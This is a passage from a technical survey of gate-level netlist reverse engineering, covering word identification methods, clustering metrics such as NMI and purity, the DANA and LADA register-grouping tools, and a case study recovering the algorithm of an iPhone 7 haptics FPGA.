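Synthesis adds differences between a word's bits that are unrelated to the operation. Geist and colleagues give the example of an adder in a processor. The carry into its lowest bit comes from other logic, perhaps a flag register, and the synthesis program may merge part of the adder with that logic to make the circuit more efficient. The lowest bit then has a different arrangement of gates from the rest, and a structural comparison may misclassify its carry as a control signal.

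They tested how much this matters by running RELIC and their own tool, RELIC-FUN, on seven netlists, before and after a second round of optimisation with the Berkeley program ABC. RELIC-FUN compares Boolean functions instead of gate arrangements. Each tool lists likely control signals, and the researchers checked how many clearly were. In an RSA encryption circuit, two of RELIC's three candidates were correct before the second optimisation, but afterwards all four of its candidates were ordinary data. RELIC-FUN went from three correct candidates out of eleven to three out of three. On the 8051, after optimisation, four of RELIC's seven candidates were correct, as were all six of RELIC-FUN's.

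These numbers are small and mixed. For a serial port and an Ethernet controller, RELIC's share of good candidates rose after the second optimisation. Functional comparison also has limits. RELIC-FUN keeps only the first suitable cut it finds for each signal, so the arrangement of the gates still somewhat affects the result. It also cannot help with the counter, whose bits compute different functions.

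Two words can also share a flip-flop. If two registers always hold the same top bit, synthesis may keep a single flip-flop for both. A method that puts each wire in exactly one group must then get one of the words wrong. Meade and colleagues list overlapping words among the main open problems. They add that a wire may behave differently depending on a control signal.

### Removing control signals before comparing

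Some of these differences come from the control signals and not from the data. Design software automatically inserts many control signals into modern designs, but the netlist does not label them. In *On using control signals for word-level identification in a gate-level netlist*, Tashjian and Davoodi (2015) look for wires whose cones are only partly alike and use the partial match to find a small set of relevant control signals. After removing the effect of these signals, they can compare what remains of the cones.

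The earlier multiplexer with a constant top bit shows how this can help. Its outputs are:

```
lower bits:  (s AND b_i) OR (NOT s AND a_i)
top bit:     NOT s AND a_3
```

The top bit does not match the others, but all four cones contain `NOT s AND a_i`, which makes the wire s a plausible control signal. If we set s to 0 and simplify, the lower bits become a_i and the top bit becomes a_3. Each is now a copy of a data bit, so all four match, and the 3-bit word becomes a 4-bit word again.

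The choice of value matters. With s at 1, the lower bits become b_i and the top bit becomes the constant 0, which matches nothing. Removing too much is also a risk, because many unrelated wires look alike once a program has reduced them to copies of other signals. The method does not change the counter, because its bits differ in how they depend on one another and there is no control signal to remove.

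Tashjian and Davoodi report that they identified many words with high accuracy on benchmarks whose words they already knew. The 2015 evaluation measured the percentage of words that the method found whole or in fragments. Meade and colleagues were less sure how much this result meant, because they did not know whether the evaluation had penalised merging separate words. If a method puts words A and B into one group, all the bits of each word are together, so an evaluator could count both words as found.

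### Scoring a grouping

For this reason Meade and colleagues adopted normalized mutual information (NMI), a measure that statisticians already used for comparing clusterings. Let N be the number of bits, n_i the size of true word i, m_j the size of recovered group j, and n_ij the number of bits they have in common. T stands for the true grouping and P for the recovered one. Then

H(T) = −Σ (n_i / N) log₂(n_i / N)

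I(T, P) = Σ (n_ij / N) log₂(N n_ij / (n_i m_j))

NMI = 2 I(T, P) / (H(T) + H(P))

H(T), the entropy of the true grouping, is the uncertainty about which word a randomly chosen bit belongs to. H(P) is the same quantity for the recovered groups. The mutual information, I(T, P), is how much knowing a bit's recovered group reduces the uncertainty about its word. NMI is 1 if the two groupings are identical and 0 if knowing the recovered group doesn't reduce that uncertainty at all.

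Purity is simpler. For each recovered group, we count the bits that come from its most common true word, add up these counts and divide by N:

Purity = (1 / N) Σ_j max_i n_ij

Suppose six bits form two words, a0 to a2 and b0 to b2. A bit is equally likely to belong to either word, so H(T) = 1. If a method wrongly splits off a2, the groups have two, one and three bits, and H(P) is 1.459. A bit's group still determines its word, so I(T, P) is 1 and NMI is 2 / 2.459, or 0.81. Purity stays at 1 because no group mixes the two words. The table compares this with other mistakes.

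| Recovered groups | Mistake | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a0 a1 a2} {b0 b1 b2} | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {a0 a1} {a2} {b0 b1 b2} | one word split | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| {a0} {a1} {a2} {b0} {b1} {b2} | every bit alone | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| {a0 a1} {a2 b0 b1 b2} | one bit in the wrong word | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| {a0 a1 a2 b0 b1 b2} | the words merged | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Purity never penalises a split, so a program can get a perfect score by grouping nothing. NMI penalises both splits and mergers, but its ranking doesn't always match how useful a grouping is to an analyst. In the table, it ranks six separate bits above a grouping with one bit out of place, although the second is surely more useful. The penalty for a merger also depends on how many words the design has. Merging the only two words in the example brings NMI down to 0, while merging two words in a design with a hundred of equal size lowers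 it only to 0.998. Neither measure accounts for bit order.

Purity and NMI can rank results on real circuits in opposite orders. Xu and Pagliarini ran DANA, a program that groups flip-flops by data flow, on nine designs. On a circuit for the SHA-3 hash function, DANA had a purity of 1.000 and an NMI of 0.665, which means that each group contained bits from only one register, but some registers were split across groups. On an AES encryption circuit, purity was only 0.257 because many groups mixed bits from different registers, yet NMI was higher, at 0.718.

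### Describing each bit by numerical features

Meade and colleagues used NMI to test three of their own methods. REWIND groups signals by RELIC's similarity score. It picks an ungrouped signal at random, adds every ungrouped signal that is similar enough, and repeats until none are left. REBUS uses the same score but starts from known input words and follows them forwards through the circuit, which avoids most of the comparisons.

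REPCA, the third method, does not compare cones directly. It describes each signal by a list of numbers, including:

- how many gates lie in its fan-in and fan-out at various depths
- its gate type, and whether it comes from a flip-flop
- how many clock cycles separate it from the chip's inputs and outputs
- how far away the nearest flip-flops are in each direction.

Many of these numbers rise and fall together, since a signal with a large fan-in at depth 3 usually has a large one at depth 4. REPCA therefore applies principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. The researchers kept the first three sums, so each signal becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and REPCA groups signals whose points are close together into words.

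REPCA sets the cutoff for nearness using W, the number of words the user expects. If all words were the same size, about one in W pairs of signals would belong to the same word. REPCA therefore samples pairs at random, sorts them by distance and sets the cutoff so that this fraction falls below it. With W at 100, for example, the closest 1% of pairs count as near. This assumes that words are equal in size and that two bits of one word are always closer than two bits of different words, neither of which holds in general.

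Unlike exact matching, REPCA can group the bits of a counter. If we used only the number of flip-flops in each bit's cone, the bits of a four-bit counter would have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are close but not equal. With a cutoff of 2.5, a word that starts from bit 1 includes all four bits, but one that starts from bit 0 misses bit 3, so the result depends on which starting bit is randomly chosen. A more serious weakness is that the coordinates describe what the logic around a signal looks like, but not which wires it contains. Two separate registers with the same kind of logic around them get nearly the same coordinates, so REPCA tends to merge them.

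The researchers used four netlists: an AES core, an RSA core and two microcontrollers (the MSP430 and the 8051). They took the true words from the original design code. They also included an older method that groups signals by their control signals. The table gives the average NMI over many parameter settings, and a range shows how that average changed with depth. The last column gives the score for putting every flip-flop in its own group, and is not from the paper.

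| | AES | MSP430 | 8051 | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flops | 6,720 | 734 | 578 | 295 |
| True words | 405 | 133 | 121 | 16 |
| Control signals | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| REWIND | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.72–0.78 |
| REBUS | 0.76 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.63–0.69 |
| REPCA | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| No grouping | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

REPCA does worse than REBUS on three of the four netlists and no better on the fourth. Its averages include runs with badly wrong settings, because the researchers varied the expected number of words from 4 to 200. Even 200 is less than half of the 405 words in the AES core. They recommend REPCA for large netlists when the analyst can guess the number of words accurately, but an analyst who hasn't found the words yet will rarely know how many there are.

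The results for REWIND confirm that no single depth suits every circuit. On the MSP430, its score rose steadily from 0.41 at a depth of two gates to 0.69 at six. On the RSA core, the score peaked at three and then declined. REWIND also slows down as depth increases. On the AES core, it took 146 seconds at a depth of two and 4,578 seconds at five, while REPCA needed about 24 seconds at any depth.

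The last row of the table gives the score for a program that groups nothing. We calculated it from the entropy that Meade and colleagues list for each true grouping, assuming that they used natural logarithms. (With base 2, the 8051's entropy of 4.47 would correspond to about 22 equal words of 26 bits, an odd result for an 8-bit processor.) On the first three netlists, the average for REBUS, which looks like the best method in the table, is within 0.02 of the score for no grouping. REBUS may well have left most flip-flops ungrouped, since it can only reach words that it can trace from the inputs. This would also explain why its scores barely change with depth, but the averages don't prove it. The RSA core is the only netlist where any average clearly exceeds the score for no grouping, and the simple control-signal method does best there.

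Meade and colleagues conclude that the field needs more accurate methods. Azriel and colleagues later recommended NMI as a common measure for this kind of work. NMI is a better measure than coverage, but a value such as 0.8 means little unless it is compared with the score for doing nothing.

### Learning what similarity means

In all these methods, a person decides what makes two bits similar, but ReBERT learns this from examples. Lizi Zhang and colleagues developed it for a paper at DATE 2025, a chip-design conference. The Wisconsin Computer-Aided Design Group (WISCAD) describes it in a notice, *Best Paper Candidate* (2024). ReBERT encodes the gates of a circuit as a sequence and is based on BERT, a language model that processes a whole sequence of words or symbols at once and represents each one in the context of all the others.

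A language model normally receives each word's position as a count from the start of the text. This suits sentences but not circuits, which branch. For example, two cones might both end in an OR gate with an inverter on its right-hand input, but have three gates in the left-hand branch of one cone and seven in the other. If we list the OR gate first, then the left branch, then the right, the inverter comes fifth in one sequence and ninth in the other, although it has the same role in both. ReBERT therefore adds a tree-based positional embedding, a set of numbers that encodes where each gate sits in the structure of the circuit. This embedding can show that both inverters feed the right-hand input of the final gate.

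A learned measure could in principle group the counter's bits into one word. If the training circuits include counters and each counter's bits are labeled as one word, the model can learn that wires driven by an inverter and by a chain of ANDs and XORs sometimes belong to the same word. A rule that requires equal cones can't group such wires. With a learned measure, the user also no longer has to weight by hand each difference between two cones.

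However, the model has to be trained on labelled circuits, which are scarce. In 2021 Azriel and colleagues suggested that a lack of training data might explain why so few researchers had applied deep learning to netlists, and proposed generating synthetic circuits. A researcher can produce labels by synthesising public design code and keeping the register names, but the model then learns the patterns of those designs and that synthesis program. An analyst who applies it to an unfamiliar commercial chip has no labels for checking whether the same patterns hold there.

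## Grouping flip-flops into registers by data flow

The cone methods need a search depth, and they work poorly on words such as counters, whose bits have different cones. Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, try to avoid both problems by ignoring what the gates compute. Their program, DANA, groups flip-flops into registers based mainly on which flip-flops feed which others.

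### A graph without gates

DANA follows the output of each flip-flop through the gates until it reaches other flip-flops, then replaces the logic in between with arrows. Each arrow runs from one flip-flop, the predecessor, to another, the successor, and means that the predecessor's bit can affect the successor's next value. It doesn't show whether this happens through a single inverter or a large multiplier.

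Consider a circuit with four 2-bit registers, p, q, r and t. The chip's inputs supply p and q, and the other two registers compute

```
r <= p + q
t <= p + 1
```

After synthesis, the circuit contains eight flip-flops, and four of them have logic worth writing out:

```
r0 <= p0 XOR q0
r1 <= p1 XOR q1 XOR (p0 AND q0)
t0 <= NOT p0
t1 <= p0 XOR p1
```

DANA keeps only the arrows:

| Flip-flop | Successors |
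|---|---|
| p0 | r0, r1, t0, t1 |
| p1 | r1, t1 |
| q0 | r0, r1 |
| q1 | r1 |

Suppose also that p and q load new values under the same enable signal, while r and t each have their own.

### One merge and one split

At the start, every flip-flop is in a group of its own. DANA then applies passes, which are simple rules for merging or splitting groups. One pass merges groups that have the same clock and control signals. In the example it gives

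```
{p0 p1 q0 q1}   {r0 r1}   {t0 t1}
```

This is right for r and t but wrongly joins p and q, which share an enable.

Another pass splits a group if its members feed different groups. Both p0 and p1 feed the r group and the t group, whereas q0 and q1 feed only the r group. The pass therefore cuts the group of four in two:

```
{p0 p1}   {q0 q1}   {r0 r1}   {t0 t1}
```

All four registers are now correct. The split works because DANA compares groups rather than single flip-flops. No two of the four flip-flops in the table have the same successors, because a low bit in an addition affects more of the result than a high bit, but this difference disappears once r and t are groups.

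The order of the passes matters because a split that comes first has nothing to act on, and the merge then leaves p and q together. Some passes also introduce errors themselves. One that merges groups by their number of successors would join p1 to q0, since each feeds two flip-flops. Even the successful sequence would fail if r and t shared an enable. The merge would produce two groups of four, and every member of one would feed the other, so the split would have no basis for separating p from q.

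### Nine passes and a vote

DANA has nine passes:

- two merge groups with the same predecessor groups or the same successor groups
- two do the same but repeat until nothing changes
- two split groups whose members have different predecessor or successor groups
- two merge groups whose members have matching numbers of predecessors or successors
- one merges groups with the same clock and control signals.

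All the flip-flops in a merged group must also have the same clock and control signals and belong to the same register stage, which is roughly the same step in the flow of data. Because synthesis duplicates some signals, DANA merges the copies before it compares control signals.

Stages are harder to find because a processor may receive little more than a clock from outside and load everything else from internal memory, so counting steps from the chip's inputs does not work. DANA assumes that all the successors of a flip-flop share a stage, and that all its predecessors share a stage. It joins stages that overlap, then separates flip-flops that feed others in the same stage. In the example, this puts p and q in one stage and r and t in another.

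DANA runs the passes in pairs, which gives up to 81 sequences if a pass can follow itself. Each sequence produces a complete grouping, and DANA counts how many of these contain each proposed group. If the most common group appears in 50 groupings, DANA considers every group that appears in at least 45 and picks the one that would leave the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. It then removes the groups that overlap with the chosen one and repeats the selection. Any flip-flop left over gets a group of its own. The resulting grouping is the starting point for another round, and DANA stops when a grouping recurs.

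DANA favours groups of eight or more because Albartus and colleagues believe that data mostly flows through large registers, while small ones handle control. This preference would be of little use in our example, where every correct group has two members. In DANA's steered mode, an analyst who knows something about the chip can add another preference, such as favouring 32-bit groups for a 32-bit processor.

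This kind of repeated refinement is still in use. Efe and colleagues separate flip-flops that have different enables, connections or dependencies on other groups, and repeat this until the grouping stops changing. They use the resulting groups to divide a netlist into pieces that a language model can rewrite as code.

### What replaces the search depth

With RELIC, Meade and colleagues normally compared cones to a depth of seven levels. DANA needs no depth limit because its search always stops at the next flip-flop, however many gates are in between. Synthesis can rearrange those gates without changing the graph, as long as the same flip-flops still depend on one another.

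Albartus and colleagues also tried merging and splitting groups by the shape of the logic between flip-flops. This made the results worse on almost all their designs, which is surprising because many earlier methods relied on the shape of that logic.

As the 2020 paper says, DANA has no thresholds that the user must choose, but the program still contains fixed numbers, such as the 10% margin in the vote and the minimum size of eight. The current documentation, *Dataflow Analysis (DANA)*, lists the minimum size as a setting. It also warns that the stage rule, which is off by default, can be too restrictive, although the 2020 paper treats it as one that all registers obey. The rule can fail on a plain shift register. Each bit feeds only the next, so the method puts the bits in different stages even if the designer wrote them as one word.

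DANA cannot recover everything that a cone method might. It gives no bit order, as Rao and Sisco point out, and in its original form it finds only words that flip-flops store. An adder's output that goes straight into more logic has no flip-flops to group. (The researchers behind *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* later extended DANA to multiplexers.)

The method's main assumption, in the words of Karadağ and colleagues, is that a register's bits "typically connect to the same surrounding registers". This assumption is useful only if different registers have different neighbours. In a fully connected neural network layer, all neurons have the same neighbours, so the method would put the whole layer in one group.

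DANA also assumes that the designer's registers still exist in the netlist. Retiming, a common optimisation, moves logic from one side of a flip-flop to the other to make a circuit faster, so the stored bits may no longer be the ones the designer named. In *Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP*, Basiashvili, Abideen and Pagliarini (2022) used this as a defence. They synthesised a small circuit from a satellite-navigation receiver with many combinations of settings, which produced 509 different netlists. DANA's groups changed with the settings. When they combined retiming with another optimisation, DANA did not recover the original structure even when set to look for 10-bit registers. They compared drawings of the groups and gave no scores, so we can't tell how much accuracy DANA lost.

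### Nine designs, with and without hints

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on five encryption and hashing circuits, three processors and OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with about 22,000 flip-flops. They synthesised each design twice, once for a custom chip and once for an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. They took the correct grouping from the register names in the source code, which DANA did not see. For most designs, NMI (the overall agreement with the correct grouping) and purity (which falls when a group mixes registers) were both above 0.90 without hints.

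The DES encryption circuit was an exception, with an NMI of 0.84 and a purity of 0.48. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, and this circuit has separate hardware for each round, with a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers. All the flip-flops share the same clock and control signals. DANA found the rounds but merged the three registers in each one into a 120-bit group, which is the p and q mistake on a larger scale. When given the expected sizes, 56 and 64 bits, DANA separated the registers and both scores rose to 0.98.

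Albartus and colleagues argue that the 120-bit groups were not wrong, because an analyst could still see the structure of the 16 rounds. Such a result is useful, but an analyst who wants to read the key during a simulation must still find its 56 bits among the 120. The hint that solved this problem came from knowing the cipher.

The OpenTitan test shows how much an analyst can learn from the graph alone. The researchers knew from public information that the chip supported AES encryption with a 256-bit key, so they looked for 128-bit and 256-bit registers that fed one another. In one cluster, a 256-bit register fed itself and a 128-bit register but received nothing from the 128-bit register. A key would be expected to behave this way, because it changes from round to round and affects the data without depending on it. The chip's documentation confirmed the guess. The researchers also looked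 for the program counter, which holds the address of the processor's current instruction, by setting DANA to favour 31-bit registers. This left 17 candidates.

Karadağ and colleagues later marked DANA's published results as not reproduced. They attribute most such failures in their survey to missing test materials or scoring tools, so this is weak evidence against the method itself. Xu and Pagliarini have since run DANA on newly synthesised versions of the same nine designs, as a baseline for a program that extends DANA.

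### Physical position as evidence

A netlist records connections but not locations. An engineer who reconstructs a netlist from photographs of a chip also learns where each flip-flop sits, but the methods described so far do not use this information. It may be useful because layout software tends to place connected cells close together to shorten the wires. Albartus and colleagues suggested using it in future work on custom chips. Xu and Pagliarini's program, LADA, uses it.

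Position alone is not enough to group flip-flops into registers. In the layout of one processor, Xu and Pagliarini found registers that overlapped, and others that spread over a much larger area than their neighbours. A program that grouped flip-flops only by proximity would probably put most of the chip's flip-flops in one register. LADA therefore uses position to correct DANA's groupings, in two steps.

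LADA first filters DANA's passes by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains each group and measuring the gap between the rectangles. It blocks a merge if the gap exceeds a quarter of the chip's width, and blocks a split if the resulting groups would be close together. Among the original nine designs, this filter substantially improved the results only for AES and SHA-3.

The second step revises DANA's finished groups. LADA looks for pairs of groups that may be fragments of one register, and finds them in three ways:

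- It pairs a flip-flop's group with the groups of its 16 nearest flip-flops.
- It traces each group's clock back through buffers and inverters, then pairs nearby groups whose clocks have the same origin. This helps when layout software has given parts of a register separate clock wires.
- It pairs groups that have similar predecessors and successors and the same clock wire.

For the last of these, LADA uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either:

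J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one group has predecessors a, b and c, and another has a, b and d, they share two of four predecessors, so J is 0.5. LADA computes J for predecessors and for successors, then takes the smaller value, because two different registers can match on only one of the two. For example, two registers that hold the inputs of an adder feed the same result register, so their successors may match perfectly, but they may load their values from entirely different places. In that case, the average would be 0.5, while the smaller value is 0. DANA's own passes require exact matches, so they can fail to group two halves of a register if one half has a single extra connection.

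### The merge score

LADA then gives each candidate pair a score:

S = 0.25 J_pred + 0.15 J_succ + 0.20 L + 0.10 K + 0.20 R + 0.10 C

J_pred and J_succ are the two Jaccard indices, which now count separately. L measures physical closeness as the share of each group's flip-flops that are among the 16 nearest neighbours of flip-flops in the other group, again taking the smaller of the two shares. K is 1 if the groups have the same clock wire and 0 if not. R measures whether their clocks have the same origin. C compares their average numbers of predecessors and successors. LADA merges the groups if S is above 0.75.

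Suppose DANA has broken a 32-bit register into two halves. They have the same predecessors, half of their successors in common, and different clock wires with the same origin. If L and C are both 0.9, then

S = 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.18 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.795

and LADA joins them. If the halves were further apart and L were only 0.2, S would be 0.655 and they would stay separate.

The weights make predecessors the most important evidence. Two groups with no predecessors in common can score at most 0.75, which is too low for LADA to merge them. LADA can still merge groups with no physical closeness if nearly everything else matches, because they can score up to 0.80. Xu and Pagliarini expected predecessors to matter more because predecessors determine what a register stores next.

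After the merges, LADA looks for groups that DANA should not have joined. It sorts each group's flip-flops by their numbers of predecessors and successors. If the flip-flops form distinct populations, the group is a candidate for splitting. LADA leaves groups of fewer than 16 flip-flops alone, and rejects a split that would produce more than six pieces or leave 65% of the flip-flops in one piece. These limits should keep it from splitting registers such as the result of an adder, whose bits naturally have different numbers of predecessors.

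### Results on the original nine designs

Xu and Pagliarini compared the two programs on DANA's nine designs, without giving DANA expected sizes:

| Design | Flip-flops | NMI, DANA | NMI, LADA | Purity, DANA | Purity, LADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 6,720 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.257 | 0.652 |
| RSA | 8,715 | 0.758 | 0.930 | 0.827 | 0.882 |
| DES | 1,984 | 0.849 | 0.929 | 0.488 | 0.964 |
| PRESENT (encryption) | 151 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
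| SHA-3 | 2,245 | 0.665 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| edge (processor) | 2,929 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.942 |
| ibex (processor) | 2,303 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| open8 (processor) | 208 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.899 |
| OpenTitan | 22,203 | 0.928 | 0.934 | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| Average | | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.805 | 0.900 |

Nearly all of the improvement in NMI comes from the five encryption and hashing circuits, and SHA-3 improved the most. DANA had split one of SHA-3's large registers into a chain of groups of about 32 bits each, and LADA's near-perfect score means that it merged almost all of these groups. Scores for the processors and OpenTitan barely changed, mostly because DANA's scores there were already high.

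Purity fell on four designs, though only by 0.001 on SHA-3 and 0.002 on ibex. The drop on OpenTitan was larger, at 0.037, which means about 800 more flip-flops were in groups where most of the bits came from another register. NMI still rose slightly there, so LADA repaired some broken registers but mixed others.

On AES, using physical position made up for a change of cell library but did not improve on DANA's 2020 result. Xu and Pagliarini could not use DANA's original netlists because the cell library used for them (the set of standard gates available to the synthesis program) has no physical layout data. With a different library, DANA's average NMI fell from 0.88 to 0.858 and its purity from 0.86 to 0.805. They consider this shift small and expected, but it was large on AES. DANA had originally scored 0.86 for NMI and 0.65 for purity on that design, almost exactly what LADA scored with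 the new library. On SHA-3, DANA scored about the same with both libraries, so LADA's gain there is a real improvement on the 2020 result.

Expected register sizes can help as much as positions do. With these sizes as hints, DANA reached an NMI of 0.92 and a purity of 0.98 on AES in 2020, better than LADA on both measures. On SHA-3, its NMI was also 0.92, well below LADA's 0.993. The comparison is rough because the libraries differ.

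### Sixty further designs

Xu and Pagliarini set LADA's thresholds by testing on the same nine designs, so those scores probably overstate its accuracy. To check, they kept all the settings fixed and ran both programs on 60 other open-source designs. LADA's average NMI was 0.896, compared with 0.871 for the other program, and purity was 0.778 for both. LADA's NMI was higher on 37 designs and lower on 18, and in half of those 18 the difference was less than 0.01.

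The improvement is statistically significant but only about a quarter as large as on the original nine designs. Xu and Pagliarini point out that DANA already scored above 0.90 on 31 of the 60 designs, which left little to gain. This can't fully explain the difference, because DANA's average was almost the same on both sets. The thresholds may fit the original designs too closely, or the original set may contain unusually many encryption circuits, where LADA helps most.

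### How much DANA owes to the clock

In all of these tests, the synthesis program used clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock to a register when it has nothing new to store. Flip-flops that load together share a gated clock wire, which is almost enough for DANA to identify the register. Without clock gating, synthesis can instead put a multiplexer in front of each flip-flop to feed back its old value. DANA discards these multiplexers along with the rest of the logic, and the flip-flops may all share one clock, which would not help DANA tell registers apart.

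Xu and Pagliarini synthesised every design again without clock gating:

| | NMI, DANA | NMI, LADA | Purity, DANA | Purity, LADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine designs, gated | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.805 | 0.900 |
| Nine designs, not gated | 0.557 | 0.648 | 0.524 | 0.605 |
| Sixty designs, gated | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Sixty designs, not gated | 0.525 | 0.574 | 0.373 | 0.370 |

DANA's average NMI fell by 0.30 on the nine designs and by 0.35 on the sixty, several times LADA's largest average gain over DANA. LADA was still better on average, but inconsistent across circuits. Its NMI was 0.73 higher than DANA's on one circuit and more than 0.80 lower on another, a simple queue. Most of its average gain on the nine designs came from PRESENT, which has only 151 flip-flops.

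Both programs may have done worse than no grouping at all on some of these netlists. Leaving every flip-flop on its own would have scored between 0.62 and 0.83 on the four netlists that Meade and colleagues used, but this score depends heavily on the design, and Xu and Pagliarini do not report it for theirs.

Basiashvili and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have found that clock gating makes DANA less accurate. When they turned it on for their navigation circuit, DANA found fewer registers, and the sizes did not match the source code. But that was one small design, and Xu and Pagliarini measured 69 designs, so clock gating probably helps DANA in most cases. Clock gating is also standard in chips that need to save power, so the higher scores with it are the better guide to what an analyst could expect from a commercial chip.

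## Using recovered words to read a phone chip and rebuild design code

NMI measures how well recovered registers match the designer's names, but it doesn't measure whether the registers help anyone understand the circuit. One team used recovered words to work out the algorithm inside a chip from a commercial phone. Another project used them with language models to turn netlists back into design code.

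### A chip from the iPhone 7

The iPhone 7, released in 2016, has a home button that does not move. A vibrating actuator imitates the click, and a chip named Maggie in Apple's firmware controls the actuator. Maggie is an FPGA, so a configuration file determines its circuit. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* describes how researchers took this file from Apple's public firmware and converted it into a netlist. They already knew the chip's purpose from leaked circuit diagrams, the firmware and patents, but wanted the exact algorithm.

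The netlist had 5,046 gates and other cells, including 1,342 flip-flops and four arithmetic blocks that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. In 36 places a wire had no source or no destination, and the team repaired these by hand once they understood the surrounding circuitry.

Most of the remaining cells were lookup tables, small memories that can each hold any function of up to four inputs. One table may combine a multiplexer with other logic, so the multiplexers an analyst would like to group do not appear as separate cells. The team wrote a program that searched each table's function for an input acting as a selector, and it extracted 1,619 single-bit multiplexers. After this and other clean-up, the netlist had 5,496 gates.

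### Splitting multiplexers by their neighbours

The team first grouped multiplexers that shared a selector. This can merge two separate words that load under the same condition, as it can in the tool by Subramanyan and colleagues, so the team then split groups based on the neighboring words. For example, a 32-bit multiplexer that feeds two 16-bit registers becomes two 16-bit multiplexers.

One split can lead to another. Suppose a 16-bit multiplexer feeds a second one, which feeds two 8-bit registers. The program splits the second multiplexer to match the registers, then splits the first to match the two halves of the second. It repeats this until nothing changes. The method depends on the registers being identified correctly, because if the two registers have been wrongly merged, neither multiplexer will split.

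The team used DANA, which groups flip-flops by data flow, to recover the registers. DANA sometimes merges control flip-flops into data registers, and because each round starts from the previous grouping, one such mistake can cause others. The team therefore found counters, communication interfaces and some state registers by other means, and gave them to DANA as fixed groups. DANA does not change these groups but uses them as neighbours when it groups the rest.

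In the earlier example with registers p, q, r and t, DANA could not separate p from q if r and t shared an enable. But r holds the output of an adder, which an analyst can recognise from its carry chain. Once the analyst fixes r as a known register, t stays separate from it, and DANA can tell p from q because only p feeds both r and t.

The researchers later tested a broader version that also gives DANA known arithmetic operations and memories. They ran it on open designs whose register names they had. The improvement was small for most designs and largest for a Hilbert transformer, a signal-processing circuit, where NMI rose from 0.85 to 0.99 and purity from 0.68 to 0.98.

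### Spreading bit order

Carries show the bit order of an adder or counter, and numbered pins show the order for memories and the FPGA's arithmetic blocks. Plain registers and multiplexers have neither carries nor numbered pins, so the team copied the order to them along the wires from components whose order was known. If an adder's outputs s0 to s3 enter an unordered register, the flip-flop that receives s0 gets position 0, the one that receives s1 gets position 1, and so on. The register's outputs take the same positions, and the team could then use them to order the next multiplexer.

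A word often has several neighbours, which may imply different bit orders. The program discarded any source that gave two pins of a word the same position and looked for a consensus among the rest. It also ignored control logic, which has no natural bit order and made the results worse. In Maggie, the program ordered 605 of 843 groups of pins, just under 72%.

This was less reliable in processors, where many operations use different parts of the same register, so the team added more detailed rules:

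- If two sources differ only by a shift, the program numbers the bits from 0. A register might take bits 2 to 5 of one adder and bits 0 to 3 of another, and both imply the same sequence.
- If the sources really conflict, each pin takes the position that most of them give it. If even one pin has no clear winner, the whole group stays unordered.
- If a source contradicts itself, the program orders what it can without that source, then consults it again for any pins that still lack a position.

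The team tested these rules on six designs, each synthesised for two families of FPGA. On average, the rules produced an order for 86% of the registers, and 97% of those orders were correct. However, the team used the original names to identify the registers and left out those of three bits or fewer. On an unknown chip, the registers would come from DANA, which may mix two words in one register, and such a register has no correct order. The 97% is therefore probably too optimistic for a chip like Maggie.

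### What people still did by hand

The automatic methods found 35 arithmetic structures, 118 registers and 160 word-level multiplexers in Maggie. Together these contain 3,251 gates, or 59% of all its gates. The researchers assigned another 688 datapath gates and 631 control gates by hand, which raised the share to 83%. They also worked out the communication interfaces by hand and had to inspect and correct the automatic results.

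Control logic was the hardest part. Several published methods assume that a controller's state flip-flops and the logic between them form a small, separate loop. In Maggie, a single loop contained more than 5,000 gates, and the controllers were so interwoven that the team often could not separate them even by hand.

They got around this by watching the chip run. They placed an adapter board between Maggie and the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed the inputs in a simulation of the netlist. Because they had recovered words and bit orders, they could read the simulated wires as numbers. At each multiplexer, the selector's value showed which word was passing through, so they did not need to know how the controller had chosen it. Over many weeks, they traced the inputs of the four arithmetic blocks back to their sources and wrote equations for what the blocks computed.

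The team turned these equations into a Python script whose outputs matched the recorded ones. They then gave the script to a signal-processing expert, who did not need to know about netlists. The algorithm estimates the actuator's position and speed, compares them with the desired movement and corrects the drive signal.

The matching outputs are good evidence for the words along the traced paths, since a word with two bits swapped would usually have produced wrong numbers. They provide little evidence about the control logic, the 926 unassigned gates or situations missing from the recordings. The researchers write that the work often felt like "groping in the dark", and they had no original names to compare with.

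They therefore repeated the process on the Hilbert transformer, whose source code is public. This time every register and every bit order was correct, and the automatic methods assigned more than 95% of the gates. An expert who had not been told what the circuit was identified it from the recovered Python code and drew a diagram much like the official one. The work took a few days, compared with months for Maggie, partly because the team had by then automated much of the tracing. But this circuit started with only 1,044 gates, and it did not test the splitting rule because the program found no word-level multiplexers.

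### Language models that rewrite cones

Efe and colleagues instead aim to produce complete design code that provably behaves like the netlist. Their November 2026 system, LOCA (Logic Cone Attack), starts from a netlist of simple gates with all names removed, including those of the inputs and outputs.

LOCA first groups related flip-flops, such as the bits of a register. It then collects all the logic that determines each group's next value, called the group's cone. If two groups use the same gate, each group gets its own copy. LOCA splits cones of more than 600 gates but keeps structures such as carry chains together where possible.

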